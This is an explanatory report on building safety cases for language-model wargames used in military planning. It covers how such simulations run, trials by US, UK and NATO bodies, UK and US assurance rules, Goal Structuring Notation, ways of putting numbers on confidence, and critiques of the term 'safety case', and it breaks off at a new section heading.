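# Safety cases for language-model simulations used in military planning and policy

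## Language-model wargames and how their results reach planners

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict or crisis and then deal with the consequences. The Prussian army used one, Kriegsspiel, to prepare its officers as early as 1824, and armed forces have continued to use wargames to train commanders and look for weaknesses in plans. A wargame can also be about a flood, a cyberattack or a diplomatic standoff.

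In the last few years, defence staffs and researchers have started using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in wargames and crisis exercises. In these language-model simulations, a model plays one or more sides, judges the moves, or both. Some of the results now go to people who write plans or set policy, and they need a reason to rely on them. A safety case can provide that reason. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The scope of the argument depends on how the simulations work and where their results go.

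A wargame's scenario sets out the starting situation. Blue is normally the friendly side and Red the adversary. Each turn represents a period of time, such as a day or six months. After the sides declare their moves, an adjudicator (a person, a rulebook or a language model) determines what each move achieves, and each decision is called a ruling. Organisers can add injects, which are prepared events that force the players to react. After the game, everyone reviews what happened and why in a debrief.

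Games differ widely in how much freedom they give players and adjudicators. The first Kriegsspiel ran on charts and tables that many officers found burdensome, and a later version, Free Kriegsspiel, let an experienced officer rule on moves by judgement. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified the games by these two freedoms separately. Chess gives little freedom to either role. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate as they like, but fixed rules settle the moves. In Free Kriegsspiel, players only move pieces, while the umpire has discretion over the rulings. In seminar games, teams talk through a crisis, and both players and adjudicators have wide freedom. Older AI methods already handle rule-bound games well. Language models made it possible to automate seminar games, because both the moves and the rulings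 are prose. Matlin and colleagues warn that these games carry particular risks, since a free adjudicator can introduce bias, inconsistency or unwarranted escalation, and the risk grows when AI systems fill both roles and fewer people are watching.

A game's purpose also affects how much a bad ruling matters. Teaching games are run to give players practice, and a bad ruling may still give them a useful problem to work on. The same ruling does more harm in an analytic game, which is run for its findings, because it becomes part of them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reserves the term "analytic game" for games built like experiments, with controlled variables, many runs and a hypothesis to test.

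### One simulated turn

Snow Globe, an open-source program from IQT Labs, is a useful example because *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains in detail how it works, including the wording of the prompts. In one game, two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both want the same province, and a language model plays each leader.

The turn begins when the software converts the briefing into a prompt. The prompt combines the record of the game so far, a written persona for the leader, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" By this point, people have already shaped the result by writing the scenario and the persona, deciding how much of the record each side may see, and picking the model.

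The model then writes a move. Snow Globe accepts free text, while other designs offer a menu, so the menu's author decides what Red can do. The software randomises the output, so two runs from the same prompt diverge. If a team of simulated advisers plays a side, a designated leader merges their answers into one, and a dissenting view can be lost at this step too.

The adjudicator, here also a language model, then receives both moves and the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." The designer chooses the length of time. Adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to produce riots or terrorist attacks that no player ordered. Hogan and Brennen report that when rulings go wrong, the model usually either repeats itself from turn to turn or invents plans the players never made.

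The ruling is added to the record, which is included in the next prompt. Unless a person edits the record, any detail invented in the ruling then counts as a fact of the game, just as the scenario does.

The analyst comes last, running the game many times and counting the outcomes. Hogan and Brennen gave each leader either a "dove" persona, told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, told to pursue the national aim even if that meant war. They ran each pairing 20 times, with a single move covering a year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run of 20 with two doves, in 4 with a dovish Azuristan and a hawkish Crimsonia, and in 14 with two hawks. They took this as a sign of realism but warned against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. The personas also had a large effect, since changing a sentence or so raised the rate of war from 5 to 70 percent in an otherwise identical scenario.

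Military versions involve more people. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), written by six officers and published in Small Wars Journal, describes an exercise on 12 November 2025 in which 32 students planned a campaign against a major power in the Indo-Pacific. Faculty had loaded the model with the scenario, doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile kill probabilities. Students typed their moves into a spreadsheet with a fixed format and a map grid, since language models handle geography poorly. The model returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words with damage tables, fuel states and new intelligence. Officers then spent 60 to 90 seconds checking it. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of missile salvos, corrected optimistic loss estimates, and re-entered the context whenever the game exceeded the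 model's memory. These corrections probably improved the game, but they also mean that its outcome depended partly on which officers were checking.

### Four jobs for the model

The least contentious use of language models in wargaming is writing material such as scenarios, injects and background papers. For *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (*Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation*, 2026), Meerveld and colleagues had wargaming experts compare texts by people with texts by a model across the stages of preparing and running a game. The model's texts matched or surpassed the human ones on every task that allowed a comparison. Meerveld and colleagues deliberately limited the study to this supporting work, which they contrast with the dangers of a model "in the driving seat". Experts can read a scenario before play and reject it, but a well-written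 briefing is not evidence that the game built on it will produce sound results.

Playing a side in a wargame is harder for a language model than writing material for the game. In 2024, German defence planners built a card-based game about the Baltic states and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than today's, play the aggressor. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations* (Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling) describes its play as simplistic and too inclined to military action, even when the prompt called for something subtler. The planners suspected that their game rules had also pushed it towards force. The same model was useful for writing new cards and for playing a journalist whose articles hinted at the aggressor's moves without revealing them.

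The third job is adjudicating. Faculty at the US Army War College used a model to adjudicate a three-day classroom game about an invasion of Taiwan, which Thomas Spahr and colleagues described in September 2025 in War Room, the college's online journal. The model compared the two teams' plans and recommended an outcome. In the first trial the faculty gave it no criteria, and it used three of its own: risk against decisiveness, coordination across land, sea, air and other domains, and work with allies. These happened to fit the curriculum. For large battles, the faculty decided who won and had the model supply the losses.

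A model can also run the whole game. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment in Norway on 28 November 2025 that began this way. The story held together well, but the centre found "critical procedural failures" in how the model ran the game. Play improved markedly once people rejoined and the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format. A model can evidently write a fluent narrative while failing to follow the game's procedures, and a reader who sees only the narrative will not notice.

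### The case for using them

Supporters' first argument is that ordinary wargames are slow and expensive. In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Jensen, Atalan and Tadross estimate that a typical analytic game for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. (CSIS is a Washington think tank; Tadross works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the government.) They add that it is hard to get a general for a day, and harder to get a Chinese or Russian participant with government ties. A simulated player costs little and is always available, so universities and junior staffs could run games that only large institutions can afford now.

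Speed is another reason to use AI in wargames. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025), the laboratory has set up a new military scenario in under two weeks, where planning commonly takes months, and it wants decision-makers to be able to run many repetitions on their own computers. In late 2025 the US Air Force sought simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026). League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours instead of dozens over months, with tighter control and a fuller record of each player's stated reasoning.

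A US Army experiment in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives some idea of what planners can learn when a wargame is easy to repeat. The staff reran one turn with different assumptions about artillery and close air support. Friendly combat power fell to 65 percent with weak artillery, 70 percent with weak air support and 55 percent with both weak, and the exercise revealed an assumption that the staff had not known they were making. The results are evidence that the output moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, but the write-up overstates them as proof that the model's logic was sound. They do not establish whether 55 percent is roughly right, though the staff did not need to know that to learn something about their plan.

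A large number of runs is weaker evidence than it looks because, as League and Dawson themselves warn, every run of a model carries the same bias. A thousand runs measure that model precisely but leave its bias unchanged. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that models playing wargames provide data about models, and none about the human behaviour that drives wars. League and Dawson reply that future decisions will probably come from people and AI working together, which makes the behaviour of models worth studying for its own sake. That may well be true, but it does not help a planner who wants to know what a human enemy would do. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND accept AI for many variations on a well-understood problem, where other methods can confirm the results, but reject it as a stand-in for an adversary's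 leader. On either view, using models saves money and time, but there is still disagreement about what a planner may conclude from the extra runs.

### Who uses them, and for what

Most uses that institutions have described publicly are for teaching or experiments. Besides the two Army colleges and the NATO centre, the CIA and In-Q-Tel, the investment firm behind IQT Labs, ran an unclassified game in April 2025 in which six people worked with AI assistants on a geopolitical crisis. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. In earlier tests, a small model, Mistral 7B, kept moving towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else. NATO's transformation headquarters has also presented work on language models that write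 scenarios and support players and adjudicators (*Artificial Intelligence integration into strategic wargames in NATO HQ SACT*, ITEC, 2025).

WarMatrix, a US Air Force system that combines AI with existing combat simulations, is the clearest public step towards real decisions. It was first used in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that the game produced "decision-informative insights" on future concepts, capabilities and force design for the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff. In the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing of August 2026, AFSIM, an established physics-based simulation, generates the outcomes of engagements, while a language model appears in a separate component for "research, planning, and analysis". The same month,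 the developer, Code Metal, announced an $80 million contract covering uses that include operational planning, according to Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract*.

Two students at the U.S. Naval War College wrote classified software that compares military courses of action in the Middle East and neighbouring regions. The college wants the software to be "readily accessible to planners and operators" (U.S. Naval War College, 2026).

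The Air Force has not said, in either document, what the language model contributed to the insights that reached its leaders, which model it was, or how often people overruled it. The Naval War College mentions "the most advanced AI" without giving details. None of these accounts traces a change in a war plan to something a language model wrote. Classification would hide any such case, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence either way.

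### From log to decision

A simulation produces a log of prompts, moves, rulings and corrections, possibly for hundreds of runs. Nobody senior will read the log, so it has to be condensed, increasingly by another language model. The British engineering firm Frazer-Nash has demonstrated models that turn bulky wargame output into usable information (*How large language models could change the game in battlefield simulation*, 2025). A speaker in ITEC's *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery* (2025) proposed having models pick out a game's key moments as it unfolds, which would also leave a model to decide what counts as a key moment.

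Results from the staff college exercise lost detail as they were condensed. A ruling could give Blue's average ship losses as 25 percent per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5. When the officers later compared courses of action for the commander, they used scores such as 8 out of 10 for tempo and 7 out of 10 for sustainability. These scores left out the spread and did not show which figures came from the missile tables, the model or an officer's correction. The speed claims also lost detail. The officers report a fivefold rise in throughput, but the nine turns were the total for two groups. Each group averaged four and a half, against one or two for teams working by hand, so the gain per group was between two and four and a half times.

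Some omissions are harder to notice because a figure is still reported, but not how it was produced. In the War College game, the model reported that a Chinese landing in southern Taiwan had failed with about 70 percent of two amphibious brigades lost. The faculty had decided the result of the battle and the language model had supplied losses to match, but the figure reads like the output of a combat model. Similarly, Hogan and Brennen's 14 wars in 20 runs could appear on a slide as "70 percent risk of war", without the invented countries, the one-line personas or their own warning about the figures. With only 20 runs, chance alone means the true rate for that exact set-up could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent.

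WarMatrix has event logging and traceability designed to let users trace a result to its source, but a decision-maker with only a slide and ten minutes is unlikely to do so. In its own briefing on the system, the Air Force credits WarMatrix with a 70 to 80 percent cut in the time needed to develop wargames and operation plans, based on a demonstration by more than 150 users, but does not explain how the reduction was measured. An official deciding whether to fund the next version could not tell from that claim whether the saving came from the language model, the physics simulation or having all the data in one place.

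## What a safety case is, and what it must show for a tool that gives advice

An official who gets a number from a wargame needs a way to find the reasons for believing it. Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because nobody can judge a nuclear reactor by reading its test results one at a time, and they developed the safety case to solve it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

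Feakins and colleagues use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and ties it to one application and one operating environment. That restriction matters for wargames because a simulation that is good enough for a classroom can be dangerous in a headquarters.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or operating records. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim, and authors sometimes leave it out because the connection seems obvious to them. Feakins and his co-authors found this omission in a published template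 for AI safety cases, which attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

A safety case also has a context, meaning the conditions under which the claim holds, and assumptions, which its writers take as true without proof. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The writers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it.

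Many engineers draw all this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, explain. Suppose a staff wants to use a language model's rulings on missile losses to choose between two naval plans, much as the students at the US Army staff college did. A small, invented part of its case might look like this:

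| GSN element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (the claim) | Rectangle | Rulings on missile losses are accurate enough to compare Plan A with Plan B |
| Context | Rounded box | One scenario, one model version and the staff's missile tables |
| Assumption | Oval | The tables describe the real weapons well |
| Strategy (the argument) | Parallelogram | Look separately at the model's errors and at errors by the officers who correct it |
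| Sub-goal | Rectangle | The model applies the tables correctly |
| Solution (evidence for that sub-goal) | Circle | Comparison of 200 rulings with losses worked out by hand |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | Officers' corrections do not favour either plan |
| Solution (evidence for that sub-goal) | Circle | Review of the correction log by someone who cannot see which plan each entry affected |

Solid arrows run from the goal down through the strategy to the sub-goals and their evidence. Hollow arrows connect the context and the assumption to the goal.

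Suppose a reviewer notices that all 200 rulings involved small salvos, while Plan B depends on surviving large ones. The comparison is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim. This defeater is realistic, because the model in the staff college exercise underestimated the density of missile salvos. The staff could test large salvos, narrow the claim to small ones, or leave the doubt in the diagram for whoever has to accept the risk.

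GSN shows how the parts of an argument connect, but as Herd and colleagues point out, it does not specify whether a goal needs all its sub-goals or only one of them, how far an assumption applies, or what to do when evidence conflicts. Two careful readers can therefore interpret the same diagram as different arguments.

Defence organisations already produce documents that resemble a safety case. A test report might record that the model matched the tables in 98 percent of rulings, without explaining why 98 percent is enough to choose between two plans. A model card is the developer's short description of a model, its intended uses and its known limits, usually written before anyone has chosen the scenario or the rules. An ethics review covers whether people should use the tool and who answers for it, so reviewers can approve an acceptable use of a tool that gives wrong answers. Accreditation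 is an official's decision to accept a simulation for one purpose. A safety case can provide reasons for that decision, but an official can also accredit a simulation without one. The United States has its own rules for accreditation.

Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case". *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data regulator, uses this term for any structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that gives confidence in some quality of an AI system. Strictly speaking, much of what a wargame needs is an assurance case about accuracy. It becomes a safety case when it makes claims about the harm that inaccurate results could do.

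### UK defence rules and AI

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), part of its safety manual, calls for a safety case where a simple risk assessment may not be enough, as with an aircraft, ship or weapon system whose risks interact. Either the senior official responsible for the programme or the user owns the case, and someone independent assures it. Work should start early in procurement, when changes cost less, and continue until disposal. These duties grew out of health and safety law and concern injury and death, so a wargame running on a laptop would rarely trigger them.

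The Ministry of Defence's AI directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), covers tools that develop courses of action or otherwise support decisions, but excludes common office software when its output carries little risk. It therefore applies to a staff officer who uses a language model to compare war plans, but probably not to a colleague who uses the same model as an office assistant to draft a background paper. A separate policy on modelling and simulation, JSP 939, may also apply.

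JSP 936 contains both requirements and recommendations. Teams must carry out a hazard analysis, define the conditions in which the AI will operate, monitor its performance and retest it after an update. They must also give each use a risk rating that takes account of the safeguards in place. Uses rated severe or critical go to the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, or exceptionally to ministers, while those rated minor stay with the organisation concerned.

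The directive's provisions on advice are weaker because they are only recommendations. When an AI system gives "advice" to an operator, the team should identify other sources of information, and when the system supports an important or risky decision, an expert should check its output. A team with a reason for skipping these measures could still comply. This is a weakness for simulations, because the two measures address misleading advice more directly than most of the compulsory ones do.

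The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to include any safety risks unique to AI in the relevant wider safety cases. Where appropriate, teams must also show that they comply with Defence Standard 00-56, the ministry's standard for managing the safety of defence systems, which defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, does not require a separate safety case for a tool that only gives advice. Writing one for a language-model simulation would therefore extend British practice beyond what the directive requires.

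Even the existing requirements are hard to apply. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed them in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. These include whether the evidence and argument are adequate, how to manage evidence, ethics, and how people and AI work together. Cockburn and Farrow see the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. The ministry calls it, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state".

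It is difficult to determine what evidence is adequate because the ministry's directive requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it, but the ministry declined to provide a scale for either. Civilian rules have a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on AI assurance and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. A wargame team that has measured its adjudicator's error rate would still have to decide for itself whether the rate was low enough.

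JSP 936 contains no worked safety case for a simulation that the team could copy. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory. A defence body may have written a safety case for a language-model simulation, but classification would probably keep it internal. In a fairly close civilian example, Lee and colleagues apply their templates to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. That system's mistakes, like those of a simulation, do harm only when somebody acts on them.

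### Safety cases for the most capable models

Since 2024, researchers have been writing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research agenda and published outline arguments. Feakins and colleagues, who approach the subject from safety engineering, think this work has lost something important. Researchers often argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with test flights as only one step. They want safety cases that begin with the design and last until the system is retired.

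A defence staff that rents a commercial model cannot fully meet this standard, because it did not help design the model. Lee and colleagues add that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the staff may no longer be using the version it assessed. They also note that many AI systems lack a stable "ground truth", a set of correct answers to test against. This problem is acute when the simulated war has not happened. The staff does control the scenario, prompts, rules, harness and human checks, and much of its case will have to rest on those.

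A safety case must also be kept up to date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, as data and adversaries change. For a wargame, even a new missile or a change in the adversary's government could make last year's evidence out of date. UK defence still buys AI through a process designed for physical platforms.

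### How advice does harm

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as fuel leaking near a hot pipe. The main hazard of a language-model simulation is a wrong result that a decision-maker trusts. The harm follows indirectly, for example when a commander sends ships within range of missiles that the simulation undercounted, or a minister rejects a ceasefire because the simulated adversary broke every one it signed.

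A simulation's result does harm only if it is wrong and someone trusts it, so a safety case has to cover how people present and use results as well as how the model behaves. Language models make wrong results easier to trust. The Ministry of Defence warns in JSP 936 that "credibly incorrect outputs" may mislead people into poor decisions. A bad ruling can read exactly like a good one, which can make it harder to notice than a fault in a physical system, which is often obvious.

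In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, treated a game's validity and its utility as separate questions. For a game to be valid, the sponsor's objectives had to suit a game and drive its design, people had to play it as designed, and the reporting had to be honest and complete. Utility depended on whether the sponsor accepted the game as valid and whether anyone acted on it, and the group noted that utility "can be negative". An invalid game that convinces its sponsor can leave a decision-maker worse off than no game.

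The Japanese navy ran a war game of its plan before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officials in charge twice rejected inconvenient outcomes, so the game could not test the plan. The navy went ahead and lost four aircraft carriers. Many other things went wrong at Midway, but the planners might at least have had a warning if the officials had accepted the game's results.

This can happen without outright lying. *Your boss players and sponsor the three witches of wargaming* (2019), by Downes-Martin, borrows three risk factors that researchers have found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The people involved thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. Downes-Martin warns that all three may apply to the people with a stake in a wargame. Language models could help with the third, since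 a complete log allows someone else to rerun the game. They also make it easy to keep running a game until a convenient result turns up.

Organisers can look for hazards using Game Element Analysis, a technique proposed in *Wargame Pathologies* (2019) that examines the "failure modes" of each element wargames have in common. In a language-model simulation, a persona might make the adversary too aggressive, the adjudicator might invent a plan that no player made, the record might carry that invention into later turns, and the summary might omit the warning about it. The summary deserves as much attention as the play. techUK (2026), a trade body, reports that language models are already helping to interpret complex wargame output and that governance is not keeping pace.

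### The master argument

No published standard sets out the whole argument that a safety case for a language-model simulation would need to make. The version below is a synthesis of the safety-case literature, the UK's rules and the concerns of wargamers:

1. The organisation has stated the intended use in writing and graded the harm that a wrong answer could do.
2. The adversary model resembles the real adversary closely enough for that use.
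3. The adjudicator rules consistently, and a reviewer can trace each ruling to a rule, a source of data or a person.
4. Escalation in the game reflects the situation and not the game's design.
5. The findings survive reasonable changes to prompts, models, rules and random seeds.
6. An independent reviewer can check all of this from the records.

Conclusion: the output may inform this decision to this degree.

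The intended use determines how much evidence the other premises need. The US Army staff that reran a turn found a hidden assumption in its own plan without needing a very realistic adversary. To give its commander a forecast of combat power, the staff would have needed far better evidence about the adversary and the rulings.

Strength in one premise cannot make up for weakness in another. A simulated adversary that attacks no matter what happens will produce very stable findings, but they will be useless if the real adversary would negotiate. Escalation needs a separate premise because the simulation's design can cause it even when the players behave sensibly, as with the riots in Snow Globe.

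The premise about independent review differs a little from the others because it does not make the game more accurate. A simulation with no usable records could be excellent, but people outside the team, usually including the decision-maker, would have no good grounds for believing so.

The words "to this degree" allow for modest uses. A case might be too weak to support a casualty estimate but strong enough to justify asking a question about logistics that nobody had raised. This makes the argument more practical than a pass or fail, but an organisation may be tempted to get approval for the modest use and then include the casualty estimate in its briefing slides anyway.

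### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. If people have to argue that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is, and in a complex system they will usually find some. Leveson would rather have analysts try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The best-known British example of an inadequate safety case is the one for the Nimrod, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case was recent, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and they treated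 the work as paperwork, a practice safety engineers call "paper safety".

A wargame team would face the same temptation, possibly more strongly. The sponsor has paid for the simulation, the demonstration has gone well, and a language model can now draft a plausible safety case in minutes. A defective aircraft may eventually crash and reveal that its safety case was wrong, but most wargames are about wars that never happen, so a bad case for a simulation could go unnoticed for years.

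Haddon-Cave's proposed remedy was to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. They think paper safety results from doing safety cases badly, and that a proper case collects evidence about risk throughout development rather than waiting until the end to justify a decision. They give a similar reply to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

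This reply is right about good practice, but the organisation that writes the safety case normally still has an incentive to conclude that the tool is safe.

Defeaters are a more direct response to Leveson, because they require the people writing the safety case to look for faults. They have to record specific doubts and deal with each one where a reviewer can see it. "The model might be biased" is too vague to be useful. A good defeater would be "Red's persona includes an instruction to pursue the national aim even if it means war, so the number of wars may reflect that instruction", because the team can change the instruction and run the game again.

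A team can fill its case with defeaters that it already knows how to answer, and there is no rule for deciding when it has found enough. A team that doesn't know how the adversary's leaders make decisions will probably miss the most important defeater. It would help if outsiders proposed some of the defeaters, particularly people who expect the simulation to fail and have nothing to lose if it does.

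### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers try to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tested two methods on a small part of a case about cyber misuse. One multiplies the confidence in each component, which is correct if the components are independent. The other adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100 percent, which gives a cautious figure whether or not the components are independent. With only seven components, both methods required about 99.3 percent confidence in each to reach 95 percent overall.

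The same arithmetic weakens the master argument. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of its six premises, multiplying those figures gives about 74 percent confidence in the conclusion, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 percent gives 70 percent. At 90 percent for each premise, the results are 53 and 40 percent. Few reviewers could honestly be even 90 percent sure that a language model plays as a particular foreign leadership would. The sensible response is to claim less in the conclusion, because raising confidence in the premises to meet a target would bring back the bias the method is supposed to control.

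Herd and colleagues use a method that separates disbelief from a lack of evidence. Given *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* pieces against it, belief is *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2). If experts endorse 18 rulings out of 20, belief is 0.82, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 0.09. If they check only two rulings and endorse both, the approval rate is 100 percent, but belief and uncertainty are each 0.5 because they have checked so few.

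The formula is easy to misuse with language models. An analyst who counted a thousand favourable runs as a thousand pieces of evidence would get an uncertainty of 0.2 percent, even though every run shared the same model and the same bias. Herd and colleagues treat sources as independent only if their evidence does not overlap, and use a different calculation when it does. The numbers can expose a weak point in a case, but they depend on people's judgement of which sources are independent and what counts as evidence in favour.

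Reviewers also differ in their judgements. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with people involved in certifying machinery and AI. They wanted different auditors to reach the same verdict on the same case but found it hard to establish objective criteria. They also thought that people with a strong background in both safety assurance and data science were extremely rare. Reviewers for a wargame would need to understand the adversary too, so qualified people would be even harder to find.

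### Whether the language of AI safety lowers military standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and given them looser meanings, which make military AI appear to meet established standards when it does not. In their account, safety engineers start by asking how much risk society will accept. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. There is no agreed threshold for AI, so a developer can write a safety case against a standard it chose itself.

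The criticism applies fairly strongly to wargames, because nobody has established an acceptable number of bad decisions per thousand simulations, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Calling a document a "safety case" might also give it some of the authority of the much stricter cases for aircraft and reactors. Feakins and colleagues worry that safety engineers would be surprised by the idea of a "national security safety case", since safety and security have traditionally been separate fields.

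A safety case for a simulation should cover only the harm that could follow from relying on its advice for a stated use. It should never count as evidence that a weapon is safe or lawful, or replace the weapon's own safety case. Before it sees the results, the organisation should also publish its threshold, or at least give it to the reviewer, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. These measures would prevent the worst misuse of the term "safety case", but they would not produce the public agreement on acceptable risk that Khlaaf and Myers West want.

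Sources disagree more sharply about whether to judge an AI system against human performance. The Ministry of Defence allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the human decision-making it replaces. This argument suits wargaming, because human games also have serious faults and nobody requires a safety case for an officer who plays Red. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure for safety-critical military uses, arguing that AI fails in different and unpredictable ways.

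For simulations, comparing the model with humans is useful but incomplete. If a language model replaces a human Red team in an annual exercise, it is reasonable to compare how often each misleads planners. But if the staff uses the model to run five hundred games that nobody would have played by hand, there is no human baseline for the most important difference, which is that one model can repeat the same mistake in every game. Five hundred colonels would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

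## Stating the intended use and grading the harm of a wrong answer

The master argument begins with the intended use because nobody can test its other premises without one. Every simulation leaves things out, and whether an omission matters depends on the question, so a simulation can only be valid for a particular question. If a game has accurate fuel tables but a Red player that attacks whatever happens, a staff could use it to estimate how much fuel its ships would burn in a month of fighting, but not to find out whether there would be any fighting.

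### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense has written this idea into Instruction 5000.61, which took effect on 17 September 2024. It covers models and simulations that any part of the department develops or uses to support its work. The instruction (DoD, 2024) defines verification as determining whether a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. If the design requires ships without fuel to stop moving, someone checks that ships in the game do so. Validation compares the simulation with the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The comparison needs a referent, such as the record of a missile's test firings. Accreditation is the official decision to accept a simulation "for a specific purpose".

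A language-model simulation can pass verification and still fail validation, for instance if the model follows its persona but the persona misrepresents the real leader. Verification is also harder than usual because part of the specification is a prompt in ordinary English, so two reviewers can easily disagree about whether a model told to be "cautious but proud" has followed that instruction.

A specific intended use, in the instruction's glossary, is a detailed statement of the class of problems, how the user will apply the simulation, and what kinds of output it will produce. "To provide strategic insight" fails on all three. An adequate statement for a small exploratory game might read:

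> The staff will use the game to find questions to investigate about fuel supply in its plan to reinforce an island. A language model will play Red and judge the moves in 50 runs of one scenario, and two officers will check its rulings. The output will be a list of questions, with no loss figures or probabilities.

The last sentence is probably the most useful, because it would make clear that a percentage on a slide falls outside the stated use. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, older guidance from the Pentagon's testing office, also recommends recording significant limitations. In its example, a hypothetical weapon model may be used to estimate how far a weapon misses its target, with a note that the model leaves out enemy countermeasures. A similar note for a wargame might be that Red never negotiates.

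DoD also sets a minimum record. It must include:

- the date of the work and who was responsible for it
- the version of the simulation and its data
- the intended use, the requirements and the criteria for accreditation
- the checks carried out, and the sources and dates of the data
- the results, with limitations, risks and assumptions
- the accreditation decision and who made it.

The version of a language-model simulation has to identify more than the game's name, because a new model, persona or harness can change the results as much as a new rulebook would.

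Practitioners should use the templates in MIL-STD-3022, a military standard, as far as practicable. STARCOM's *Model Management* (2026), an instruction from the US Space Force's training command, lists the four documents the templates cover: an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, a verification and validation report, and an accreditation report.

The department's policy is to balance the effort spent on each simulation against the "importance, risk, and impacts" of using its results, but the instruction contains no scale for doing so.

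The department has since started calling itself the Department of War. In early September 2026, its official list of issuances still showed the instruction with its original date and no change number, so the department had not formally amended it by then.

### Who validates a simulated foreign leader

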